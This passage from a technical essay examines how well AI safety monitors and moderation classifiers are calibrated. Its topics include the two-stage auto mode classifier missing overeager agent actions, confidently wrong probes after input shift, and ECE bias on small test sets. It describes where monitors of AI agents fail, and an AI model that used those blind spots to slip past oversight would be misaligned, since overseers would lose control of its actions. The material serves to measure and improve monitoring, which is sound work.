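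A full curve would help people improve the classifier. It might show that the first stage alone, with a higher threshold, could match the 0.4% false-alarm rate and miss fewer than 17% of overeager actions, which would make the second stage unnecessary. A curve would be even more useful for the ambiguous tasks, where the classifier's verdicts were no better than chance overall. The sycophancy oracle's verdicts were also no better than chance, but its scores had an AUC of 0.83. If the classifier's scores also ranked unsafe actions above safe ones, a new threshold might help. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to change what the classifier reads or how it reasons.

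One reply is that a classifier that returns only a verdict may have no usable score. This is a good defence for outside researchers such as Ji and colleagues, who could observe only whether auto mode allowed or blocked an action. It is weaker for Anthropic, at least for the first stage, which answers with a single token. The difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" could serve as a score, as it did for the oracle. The second stage is harder to score because the model has usually settled on an answer by the time it finishes reasoning, so the probability of either verdict is probably close to 0 or 1.

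Developers can still get several operating points from a classifier like this. They can vary the final instruction from cautious to permissive, which is already the only difference between auto mode's two prompts. They can also run the second stage several times on the same action and use the share of "block" verdicts as a score. Five runs would give six possible scores, enough for a rough curve, but would take five times the compute, and every detection rate on the curve would still be estimated from the same 52 real positives.

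## Safety classifiers whose stated confidence is wrong

Reviewers can treat a score between 0 and 1 as a probability only after comparing it with outcomes. If four of five runs of auto mode's second stage voted to block an action, the chance that the action is unsafe would not necessarily be 80%. A model that misreads an instruction the same way every time would give a harmless action five votes out of five.

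### Language models as content moderators

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, made this comparison for language models that decide whether to flag content. The benchmark joins seven existing safety datasets, which include toxic dialogue, jailbreak prompts, descriptions of immoral acts and harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. Hu drew about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful, and gave every model the same choice between (A) flag and (B) do not flag. The score is the model's log-odds,

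z = log( P(A) / P(B) )

The model flags an item when z is above zero, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it chose. ECE here compares that confidence with how often the answer was right, as in Guo and colleagues' definition.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | Fitted temperature T | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |
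| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 2.7 | 0.048 |

Half the items in the test set were harmful, and Llama flagged so many harmless ones that only about 52% of its flags were correct. OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was almost the lowest of the six models. ShieldGemma, a model built for moderation, missed 50.2% of harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm, but its ECE of 0.178 was also lower than the general models' average of 0.205.

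Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's ECE was 0.030 on the harmful items and 0.730 on the harmless ones, and OLMo's was 0.310 and 0.063. These figures mostly repeat the error rates and are a poor test of calibration. A monitor that gave all ten requests in the invented example a score of 0.40 would be perfectly calibrated, but its ECE would be 0.6 on the unsafe requests and 0.4 on the safe ones.

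The direction of the errors depends partly on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters for the two answers, OLMo went from missing 80% of immoral acts and flagging 3% of acceptable ones to missing 2% and flagging 73%. This looks similar to the activation oracle's default "No", where a fixed bias toward one answer puts the threshold in the wrong place. Hu does not report AUCs, so it is unclear whether a higher threshold would make Llama a good classifier, but readers could check this using the item-level scores that Hu released.

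### What temperature scaling changes

All six models were overconfident. To correct this, Hu divided each model's log-odds by a constant, the temperature:

p = σ(z / T)

Hu chose the temperature that made the true labels most likely on half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. At Llama's temperature of 9.0, a stated 99% becomes 62%, and at OLMo's 2.7 it becomes 85%.

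Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions. Dividing z by a positive number keeps its sign, so both error rates stay the same. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the constant b fixed at zero, so it cannot correct a bias towards one answer. This is probably part of why Llama's ECE was still 0.118 afterwards.

The order of the items by confidence does not change either. If a team sends the half of the items with the lowest confidence to human reviewers, Gemma's error rate on the rest falls from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's falls only from 32.2% to 24.7%, the smallest improvement of the six. OLMo's confidence was fairly close to its accuracy on average, but it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

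The corrected probabilities also apply only to content that is about half harmful. If the base rate changes from π to π′ while harmful and harmless items otherwise stay alike, the odds p/(1 − p) change too:

new odds = old odds × [ π′/(1 − π′) ] / [ π/(1 − π) ]

An item with a calibrated probability of 90% on the benchmark has odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where 1% of content is harmful, the same item has odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A platform would therefore have to adjust these probabilities for its own base rate before showing them to anyone.

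### Confident errors after the inputs shift

A monitor's calibration can also fail when the model that supplies its inputs changes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from a language model's last-token activation vector, rescaled to length 1. They then simulated model updates by adding random noise to the vectors of 2,000 test comments, without retraining the classifier.

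Without noise, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. With noise of 0.028 in each dimension, it fell to about 0.50. Accuracy dropped to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. High-confidence errors, in which the chosen answer had a probability of at least 0.8, made up 72% of all errors. Sahoo and colleagues call this share the silent failure rate. Predictions with 90% confidence were right 56% of the time.

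The classifier's formula explains why it stayed confident. Noise ε changes the log-odds from w·x + b to w·x + w·ε + b. The extra term often flips the sign, which makes the decision wrong, but it does not tend to bring the log-odds closer to 0, so the classifier still produces probabilities near 0 and 1.

ECE, calculated over five equal bins from 0.5 to 1.0, rose from 1.2% to 22.6% according to the paper's text, but from 6.1% to 26.9% according to the caption of its calibration plot. The paper also reports that high-confidence errors made up 38.4% of all test comments and 72% of errors, but at an accuracy of 51.7%, the first figure would be about 80% of errors. All the results come from one random seed, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

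The shift was also larger than the paper suggests. The paper equates noise of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, but random noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, which is enough to turn a vector of length 1 by about 31°. The researchers warn that real updates may change activations differently.

The AUC of 0.50 already shows that the classifier had stopped working, so ECE was not needed to detect the failure. Both measures need fresh labels, and an operator without them could watch only the mean confidence, which fell by just 14%. The practical harm would come from rules that rely on confidence. If the operator sent only cases with confidence below 0.8 to a person, that person would never see 72% of the errors.

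### Calibration does not fix the false-alarm rate

A model's stated probability that an input is unsafe can vary a lot with the wording of the question, so a threshold on calibrated probabilities may not carry over to new data better than a threshold on raw scores. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven models that read both images and text. Each model judged every input under 15 wordings of the same question. The standard deviation of the stated probability for the same input averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark.

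The researchers used the training data of UnsafeBench, an image dataset, to fit their corrections and to choose thresholds that gave a 5% false alarm rate. They then applied both unchanged to UnsafeBench's test data and to HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with text queries. The results below are averages over the seven models, and ECE is the binary version.

| Score | ECE, UnsafeBench | False alarms, UnsafeBench | ECE, HoliSafe-Bench | False alarms, HoliSafe-Bench |
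|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 wordings, raw | 0.109 | 6.0% | 0.163 | 17.4% |
| Mean of 15 wordings, calibrated | 0.049 | 6.0% | 0.097 | 17.4% |
| One selected wording, calibrated | 0.042 | 5.1% | 0.133 | 19.5% |

On average, false alarms on the second benchmark were more than three times the budget, with or without calibration. Individual models varied widely, with false-alarm rates on HoliSafe-Bench ranging from 2.6% to 27.0% for the raw mean.

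The first two rows have the same false-alarm rates because the correction for the mean was Platt scaling in all seven models. Platt scaling kept the inputs in the same order, so a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms flags the same inputs before and after the correction. Even perfect calibration on the new benchmark would not have guaranteed 5%, because a benchmark with more borderline safe inputs will have more of them above the threshold. As with the agent monitors, an operator has to check the threshold on the new data.

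Weng and colleagues also scored a monitor that ignores its input and gives everything a 0.403 probability of being unsafe, which is the share of unsafe images in the training data. Its ECE was 0.022 on UnsafeBench and 0.026 on HoliSafe-Bench, lower than any in the table. But its AUC is 0.5, compared with an average of 0.731 for the raw mean. Like the monitor that gave all ten requests a score of 0.40, it is well calibrated but useless as an alarm.

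In practice, selecting a monitor only for the quality of its probabilities can also produce a poor detector. The researchers picked one wording for each of seven models by log loss, which penalises confident errors most heavily. For two models, the chosen wording tended to rank unsafe images below safe ones, with test AUCs of 0.43 and 0.35. On the training data, these wordings made more errors than a typical wording, but fewer of their errors had a confidence above 90% (29% of errors against 71% for one model, and 57% against 93% for the other). At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the two monitors caught 3.5% and 3.0% of unsafe images, while wordings chosen for detection caught 34% and 35% with the same models.

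### A detector whose ECE followed its AUC

ECE sometimes adds little information beyond AUC. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) studies detectors of the fake user profiles that fraudsters create to promote items in recommender systems. The five settings below range from easy, where the fake profiles are crudely generated, to hard, where each one copies a real user's history and adds one to three promoted items.

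| Setting | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, simple fakes | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| Film ratings, varied fakes | 0.945 | 0.090 |
| DVD ratings, simple fakes | 0.877 | 0.177 |
| Musical instruments, copied profiles | 0.805 | 0.263 |
| Film ratings, copied profiles | 0.494 | 0.374 |

Apart from ties, ECE rose whenever AUC fell across all ten settings the researchers tested, so someone who wanted to know only which settings were hard could have used AUC alone.

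The failing detector's scores suggest that it was unsure, rather than "confidently wrong" as Swarup and colleagues conclude. Only 4.7% of the test profiles in the last row were fake. If the detector overstated the probability of a fake in every bin, an ECE of 0.374 means that its average stated probability was about 0.42, which is closer to "don't know" than to certainty. A detector fitted as though about half of all profiles were fake would behave like this. The assumed base rate hardly matters when the evidence is clear, and the probabilities end up near 0 or 1, but they fall back towards one half when the evidence is weak.

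That would also explain why the two measures moved together. If so, correcting the base rate would remove most of the calibration error and leave the AUC at 0.494. Calibration would still matter to an investigator who read 42% as the chance that a particular customer was committing fraud.

### When a monitor needs probabilities

The clearest need for calibration arises when a rule weighs costs by the score. Let λ be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. For an item with probability p of being harmful, an alarm is the cheaper choice when λp > 1 − p, or

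p > 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm above 4.8%. Suppose the operator applies this rule to OLMo's raw scores, and that the fitted temperature of 2.7 would have made those scores accurate. A raw score of 4.8% then corresponds to a true probability of about 25%, so the operator would miss every item with a true probability between 4.8% and 25% that the rule was meant to catch.

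An operator with labelled data could avoid the problem by trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the lowest total loss, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. This works well if λ is the same for every case. For a coding agent it usually isn't, because wrongly allowing the agent to delete a database does far more harm than wrongly allowing it to read a file. If the probabilities are calibrated, the formula gives a threshold for each kind of action. Otherwise, the operator needs labelled examples of every kind to choose and test each threshold separately.

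When monitors are combined, an overconfident one can override a better one. If two monitors make independent errors given the truth, and half of all items are harmful, their odds of harm can be multiplied. Suppose one monitor gives an item a 99% probability of being harmful and a second, well-calibrated monitor gives it 10%. The combined odds are 99 × 1/9 = 11, or a probability of 92%. If the first monitor is as overconfident as Llama, its 99% should be 62%, and the combined probability is only about 16%. A developer can also train a joint monitor on labelled examples, as Gao did, so that the weight given to each score is learned from the data.

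Choosing between finished monitors takes only their error rates. Hu compares moderators by their expected cost per item at a base rate π:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

When 5% of content is harmful and both kinds of error are weighted equally, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the six, at 0.12. Never flagging anything would have a weighted error of only 0.05, and it would also do better than OLMo in every other combination of base rate and error weights where Hu finds OLMo the best choice.

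Calibration matters least when people use only the order of the scores, or when the monitor raises alarms at a single threshold that the operator has tested on similar data. An early study of such a monitor can leave out expected calibration error (ECE) with little loss, especially since ECE estimates tend to be too high on small test sets. A study that leaves it out should call the monitor's outputs scores, not probabilities.

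## Why a perfectly calibrated classifier shows a large calibration error on a small test set

A monitor whose probabilities are exactly right still has an ECE above zero on almost any test set, because the share of unsafe examples in each bin varies by chance. On a small test set, this chance error can be larger than the miscalibration that researchers are trying to measure.

### A simulation with perfect calibration

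Roelofs and colleagues showed this with simulated data, which let them make the calibration perfect by design. They fitted a smooth distribution to the confidence scores of an image classifier, ResNet-110, on a standard set of small photographs. They then drew 200 scores from that distribution and randomly marked each answer right or wrong, with the probability of being right equal to its score. They sorted the 200 answers into 15 equal-width bins, calculated the ECE, and repeated the simulation a million times.

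The ECE was consistently well above the true calibration error, which was zero. The published parameters of the fitted distribution imply a typical ECE of about 0.07. They also imply that about 93% of the scores fall in the top bin, which leaves about 13 answers for the other 14 bins. The error comes from these sparse bins. If one of them holds two answers, each with a score of 0.6, the share of right answers can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the gap between that share and the score is at least 0.1 and may be as large as 0.6.

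Roelofs and colleagues used a squared version of ECE:

squared-error ECE = √( Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)² )

They chose it because it is more sensitive to very badly calibrated predictions, which tend to do more harm, but it also gives more weight to the large gaps in nearly empty bins. The ordinary ECE, which averages the absolute gaps, would be only about 0.02 in the same simulation because most of the scores are close to 1, as is common for accurate image classifiers. A less certain safety monitor would show a larger calibration error by chance.

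### How the chance gaps add up

Suppose a bin holds k examples, each with probability p of being unsafe. The number of unsafe examples then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. The observed share of unsafe examples equals p on average, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). With five examples and p = 0.5, the observed share is always at least 10 percentage points from p, and the average gap is 19 points.

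ECE averages the absolute values of the gaps, so gaps above and below zero don't largely cancel across bins, as they would if ECE kept their signs. A bin where the share of unsafe examples is 10 points too high and a bin where it is 10 points too low each count as a 10-point gap. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the same problem as a reuse of data. The same labels provide the observed frequencies and serve to measure the distance from them, so noise in the frequencies increases the measured error.

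For a normal distribution, the average absolute distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The binomial distribution is close to normal when k is large, so

average gap in a bin ≈ √(2/π) · √( p(1 − p) / k )

With n examples in b equal-sized bins, each bin holds k = n/b examples and has the same weight. The expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated monitor is then the mean of these gaps:

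expected ECE ≈ √( 2b / (πn) ) · mean of √(p(1 − p))

If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mean of √(p(1 − p)) is the area under a half-circle of radius ½, which is π/8 or about 0.39. This gives the following values for a perfectly calibrated monitor.

| Test examples | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
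| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

The calibration error that arises by chance halves when the test set is four times as large, and it grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins. *TCE* (2023) reports a calibrated model whose ECE was 0.027 with 50 bins and 0.114 with 1,000. The error grew by a factor of 4.2, close to the √20 (about 4.5) expected from using 20 times as many bins.

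Researchers with a finished test set don't have to assume evenly spread scores. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives a version that uses the actual number of examples nₖ in each bin and the centre pₖ of the bin:

expected ECE ≈ (1/n) · √(2/π) · Σₖ √( nₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) )

For the ten invented requests at the beginning, with six in the lower bin and four in the upper, this gives an ECE of about 0.15. Their actual ECE was 0.04, much lower than a perfectly calibrated monitor would usually get on ten requests.

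### Where the approximation is rough

The formula relies on the normal approximation, which works best in large bins. A common rule of thumb requires at least five expected positives and five expected negatives in each bin. A bin centred on 0.05 needs 100 examples to meet this rule, so a test set with ten equally full bins needs 1,000. If 50 examples are split equally among ten bins, each bin has only five, which is too few for any bin to meet the rule.

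The formula is still fairly accurate with ten bins of five examples, where it gives an expected ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.145 from exact binomial calculations. It is less accurate for individual bins. At p = 0.5 it slightly understates the average gap (0.178 instead of 0.188), and at p = 0.02 it overstates it (0.050 instead of 0.036). With 15 bins, each holds only three or four examples, so the formula's estimate of 0.17 is less reliable.

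Equal-width bins rarely hold equal numbers of examples, as the image classifier shows. The second formula allows for this.

Both formulas also give an average over many possible test sets, and the ECE on any one test set can differ a lot from that average. With 50 examples in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated monitor would have an ECE between roughly 0.07 and 0.21 on about 95% of test sets. An observed ECE of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, and even a perfectly calibrated monitor would usually have an ECE above 0.08.

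### Scores close to 0 or 1

The chance error depends on √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.3 at p = 0.9 and about 0.1 at p = 0.99. If a calibrated monitor assigns a set of examples a 99% probability of being unsafe, nearly all of them will be unsafe, so the unsafe fraction varies little by chance.

Two perfectly calibrated monitors can have very different expected ECEs when each is tested on 50 examples with ten bins. A monitor that spreads its scores evenly has an expected ECE of 0.14. A second monitor that gives half of the examples a score of 0.01 and half a score of 0.99 fills only two bins, and its expected ECE is about 0.016. Choosing the better-calibrated monitor by ECE would nearly always select the second, which is much better at separating safe from unsafe examples but no better calibrated.

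*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a study of image classifiers, found that changing the bin size can reverse the conclusion about whether more accurate models are better calibrated. The problem is worst when the models differ widely in accuracy. Chance error may be part of the reason, because more accurate models tend to have scores closer to 0 or 1, so adding bins increases their chance error less.

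A low base rate has a similar effect. If each of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and the monitor scores each one 0.01, its expected ECE is about 0.0025.

Scores near 0 or 1 reduce only the part of the calibration error that comes from chance. If a monitor assigns a score of 99% to a group of examples and is right on 60% of them, the gap in that bin is 0.39, which is easy to detect on a small test set.

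### Miscalibration that wide bins hide

ECE can also be too low, because gaps in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin. Suppose a monitor gives half of the requests a score of 0.6 and the other half a score of 0.8, but 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are unsafe. Every score is off by 0.2. With two bins divided at 0.5, all the requests fall in the upper bin, where the mean score and the share of unsafe requests are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero however large the test set is. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.2.

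Ten bins can also be too few. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) constructs a model whose stated probabilities alternate between too high and too low as the score rises. If the error is always 0.2 in size and goes through 25 such cycles, the paper's result implies that the squared-error ECE with ten bins is at most 0.13, even with unlimited data.

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) proves that the calibration error after binning is at most the true error, and that chance makes the average ECE at least as large as this binned error. The paper concludes that the average ECE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true error.

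In small tests of safety monitors, the upward error is usually the bigger concern. Chatterjee and Barber note that standard classifiers usually produce smooth or steadily increasing probabilities, so the true gap rarely changes direction many times. A monitor might well be overconfident at both ends of its range, but two or three bins are often enough to show that. If a monitor combines several rules or models, its gaps could be more irregular and harder to detect with few bins.

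### How many bins to use

Futami and Fujisawa derived how the best number of bins grows with the test set. With B equal-width bins, their limit on the average distance between the ECE and the true calibration error is

average distance ≤ (1 + L) / B + √( 2B · ln 2 / n )

L is the fastest rate at which the true probability changes with the score. The first term is the error from wide bins, which falls as B grows, and the second is the chance error, which rises. Their sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n. The total error then shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many examples. With the number of bins fixed, four times as many would halve the chance error, but reducing the error from wide bins takes more bins, which raises the chance error unless there are more examples.

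The result gives a rate of growth, but the actual number of bins depends on L, which researchers don't know. In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa used the cube root of n, rounded down, which would be 5 bins for 200 examples. If L is 1, as it would be for a calibrated monitor, the limit for 200 examples is smallest at about 13 bins, but it is still 0.45, several times the chance error of 0.08 that the earlier formula gives for 13 bins. The theory is therefore useful for deciding how quickly to add bins as a test set grows, but less useful for choosing between 5 and 13.

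Roelofs and colleagues also found in simulations that the best number of bins grew with the size of the test set for a miscalibrated model, but was four or fewer for a perfectly calibrated one, because there was no miscalibration for extra bins to reveal. Choosing the right number therefore requires knowing how badly calibrated the monitor is, which is what the test is meant to measure.

Keeping a fixed number of examples in each bin stops the error from shrinking as the test set grows. If each bin holds 20 examples, the number of bins rises with n, and the expected ECE of a calibrated monitor with evenly spread scores stays at 0.07 for any test set size. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* and call the remaining error a "noise floor". Chatterjee and Barber observed the same effect with four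 models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They compared squared-error estimates from samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews with a corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews. With an average of 20 reviews per bin, the estimates were too high at every sample size. With √n bins, they gradually approached the corrected estimate as the sample size increased.

The trade-off is different for researchers who only want to know whether a model is miscalibrated. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) calculates, for models that forecast a continuous quantity, the largest number of bins that still allows a test to detect an error of a given size. In one example with 5,000 observations and an error that changes direction many times, the limit is 303 bins. The limit grows with the square of the number of observations, so for 200 observations it would be below one, and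 no choice of bins would detect that error reliably. However, the formula is only approximate for so small a sample.

### Why ECEs from different studies are not comparable

With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated monitor could easily have an ECE of 0.14 on 50 examples and 0.03 on 1,000. A miscalibrated monitor with an ECE of 0.05 on 5,000 examples would appear better calibrated than the perfect one tested on 50.

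The same problem affects comparisons within a study. Suppose researchers test a perfectly calibrated monitor on 500 examples and also report results for ten kinds of attack with 50 examples each. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, the expected ECE is about 0.04 for the whole set and 0.14 for each kind of attack. The monitor would look badly calibrated on every kind of attack but well calibrated overall.

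The number of bins alone can more than double the ECE. In *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters*, a model tested on 1,000 simulated cases had an ECE of 0.025 with 5 bins and 0.059 with 50. The ECE expected by chance from a perfectly calibrated model rose from 0.019 to 0.056, so chance could account for almost all of the measured error. At every number of bins tested, the model's ECE stayed within the 95% range for a perfectly calibrated model. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues point out that the arbitrary choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results", deliberately or not.

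The positions of the bin edges also affect the ECE, especially for language models that write their confidence as a percentage. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of these percentages are one of only two or three values, such as 95 and 100. Moving an edge past one of those values puts many examples in a different bin. For GPT-5.2 on a general knowledge test, the relative difference in ECE between using 10 and 20 bins was up to about 13%.

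Chance error also inflates the ECEs of the content moderators that Hu tested. After temperature scaling, three of the six general models had an ECE between 0.035 and 0.038 on about 700 items per split. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged about 0.037 if the items were spread evenly over ten bins. Averaging over Hu's 20 random splits makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the upward bias. These three models may therefore have been almost perfectly calibrated on that benchmark, but Llama's ECE of 0.118 is too high for chance to explain.

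### How much miscalibration a small test can detect

Simply subtracting the error expected by chance from a measured ECE removes too much when the monitor is miscalibrated, though better estimators exist. If the true gap in a bin is large, chance makes the observed gap bigger about as often as it makes it smaller, and the two effects nearly cancel. Consistent with this, Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias in measured ECE was greatest for perfectly calibrated models and generally shrank as the true error grew.

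The squared-error version shows how the two combine. Chatterjee and Barber calculate that, for a calibrated model with evenly spread scores and b equal-width bins, the expected square of this ECE is almost exactly b/(6n). If the true error is T and the bins are narrow enough to reveal it, then approximately

expected squared value ≈ T² + b / (6n)

With 200 examples and 15 bins, chance alone adds 0.0125 to the squared calibration error, so a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of about 11%. A true error of 5% raises the squared error only to 0.015, which gives an ECE of about 12%. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, an average estimate of 12% from 200 examples could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of the scores.

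They also measured how often a test would detect miscalibration of a given size. They spread the scores evenly and set the true probability to a power of the score, which let them vary the true error. They declared a model miscalibrated if its ECE exceeded that of 95% of perfectly calibrated models on a test set of the same size. With fewer than 500 examples, this procedure reliably detected only errors above 10%. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. These limits held for both the standard ECE and the best of their improved estimators.

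The approximation above shows why detecting a small calibration error takes so many examples. With 1,000 examples and 15 bins, chance adds 0.0025 to the expected squared calibration error, and that amount typically varies by about 0.001 between test sets. A true error of 2% adds only 0.0004, which is too little to detect against that variation. With 10,000 examples, chance adds only 0.00025 and the variation falls to about 0.0001, so the same true error can usually be detected.

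By the same reasoning, the smallest calibration error that a test would detect nine times out of ten is roughly 15% with 200 examples and 30% with 50. The figure for 50 examples is especially uncertain, and both assume that the monitor's scores are evenly spread. If the scores were closer to 0 or 1, there would be less calibration error due to chance, so a test might detect smaller errors.

A small test can therefore reveal severe miscalibration, such as Llama's before temperature scaling. But a test with 50 examples would probably miss errors as large as those of the other five models in Hu's comparison. Even if such a test finds no significant miscalibration, the monitor's probabilities could still be wrong by 10 or 20 percentage points on average.

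## Other ways to measure calibration with few examples

Researchers with 50 to 500 examples can correct ECE for chance, compare it with the value chance alone would produce, or use measures that need no bins. These methods reduce the bias of plain ECE, but their results still vary a lot between small test sets.

### Subtracting the chance variance

The squared gap in a bin is too large on average, and the excess equals the variance of the observed share of unsafe examples. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of that variance from each bin:

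corrected squared error = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · [ (p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)² − ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ) / (nₖ − 1) ]

It comes from meteorology, where Bröcker (2012) and Ferro and Fricker (2012) proposed it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) studied how much data it saves in machine learning.

Suppose a bin holds ten examples, all with a score of 0.70, and six are unsafe.

- The squared gap is (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.0100.
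- The estimated chance variance is 0.60 × 0.40 / 9 = 0.0267.
- The corrected value is 0.0100 − 0.0267 = −0.0167.

The estimated squared error can be negative, although the true value cannot, when the gap is smaller than chance would usually produce. If only three of the ten were unsafe, the corrected value would be 0.160 − 0.023 = 0.137, and its square root, 0.37, would indicate a large calibration error.

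Bins with negative values have to stay in the sum, because setting them to zero would bring back much of the upward bias. A negative total has no real square root, so a study can report either the total or an error of zero with a note. Bins with a single example drop out, because the formula would divide by zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to estimate the squared calibration error to a given relative accuracy grows roughly with the number of bins for the plain estimator, but only with its square root for the debiased one. Going from 10 bins to 40 takes about four times as many examples with the plain estimator and twice as many with the debiased one. The debiased estimator needs fewer additional examples because its errors can be positive or negative and partly cancel across bins, whereas every bin adds a small error in the same direction to the plain estimator.

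They don't cancel completely. With evenly spread scores and ten bins, about one in twenty perfectly calibrated monitors would have a corrected error (the square root of the total) above 0.19 on 50 examples, 0.09 on 200 and 0.06 on 500.

The correction also does not fix miscalibration hidden inside wide bins. When Kumar and colleagues measured an image classifier on 25,000 images, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. The correction applies to the squared-error version of ECE, which is never smaller than the ordinary version on the same bins. For the ordinary version, they offer only a heuristic correction, without a proof. A paper should therefore state which version it reports.

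### Equal-sized bins and the monotonic sweep

Researchers can sort the examples by score and split them into bins of equal size, which avoids the nearly empty bins that cause much of the trouble. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried, most clearly when the scores were bunched near 1. Equal-sized bins work less well for language models that write their confidence as one of a few percentages, because a cut can separate examples with identical scores.

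Roelofs and colleagues proposed the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It assumes that the true share of unsafe examples never falls as the score rises, so it treats any fall between neighbouring bins as noise. The sweep starts with two equal-sized bins and adds one at a time. When the share first falls from one bin to the next, it goes back to the previous number of bins to calculate ECE.

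For the ten invented requests from the beginning, with any left-over requests going to the lower bins, the sweep runs as follows.

| Bins | Share unsafe in each bin, lowest scores first | Any fall? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20, 0.60 | no |
| 3 | 0, 0.67, 0.67 | no |
| 4 | 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1 | no |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50, 1 | no |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50, 1, 1 | no |
| 7 | 0, 0, 0.50, 1, 0, 1, 1 | yes |

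For ten requests, the sweep selects six bins, and the ordinary ECE rises from 0.04 with the original two bins to 0.14. The monitor ranks these requests well, so the shares keep rising from bin to bin even when the bins are tiny. With a perfect ranking, the sweep would continue until every example had its own bin. A monitor can rank a small test set perfectly by luck, and the sweep does not subtract chance variance.

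In simulations based on ten image classifiers, the sweep nevertheless had a lower mean absolute bias than the debiased estimator when both used equal-sized bins (0.347 against 0.504, apparently in percentage points). The debiased estimates also varied more between samples. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator had the lower bias, partly because the sweep chose too many bins. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two depends on how well calibrated a researcher expects the model to be.

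A better estimator can change which recalibration method you choose. For each of the ten classifiers, the researchers used the estimators to choose which of three recalibration methods would leave the smallest true error. Using the sweep led to the right method for seven classifiers, and using plain ECE with equal-width bins led to it for three. These comparisons used full benchmark datasets, so they are weak evidence about a test with 50 examples.

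### Comparing the result with perfect calibration

A null comparison asks how large the ECE would be if the monitor's probabilities were exactly right. It takes four steps:

1. Keep the monitor's scores for the test examples and set the true labels aside.
2. Give each example a new random label, "unsafe" with a probability equal to its score.
3. Calculate ECE with the same bins as in the study.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and find the share of these ECEs that are at least as large as the observed one.

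With only ten requests, we can calculate exactly how a perfectly calibrated monitor with these scores would perform. Its ECE with two bins would average 0.14. The observed 0.04 is the lowest value that any set of labels could give, and a perfectly calibrated monitor would get it 18% of the time. So the data provide no evidence of miscalibration, but ten requests could hardly have provided any unless the probabilities were very wrong.

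This comparison requires no formula for the bias and no assumption about how the scores are spread. It works for the sweep and the debiased estimator as well as for plain ECE, as long as each repetition runs the whole procedure, including any choice of bins. It does assume that the examples are independent. If a test set contains ten versions of each attack, drawing random labels independently will underestimate the expected ECE.

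The 2026 paper on mixed neural posterior estimation makes this kind of comparison. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) instead use a corrected estimate from a much larger sample. Teams testing safety monitors rarely have that many examples.

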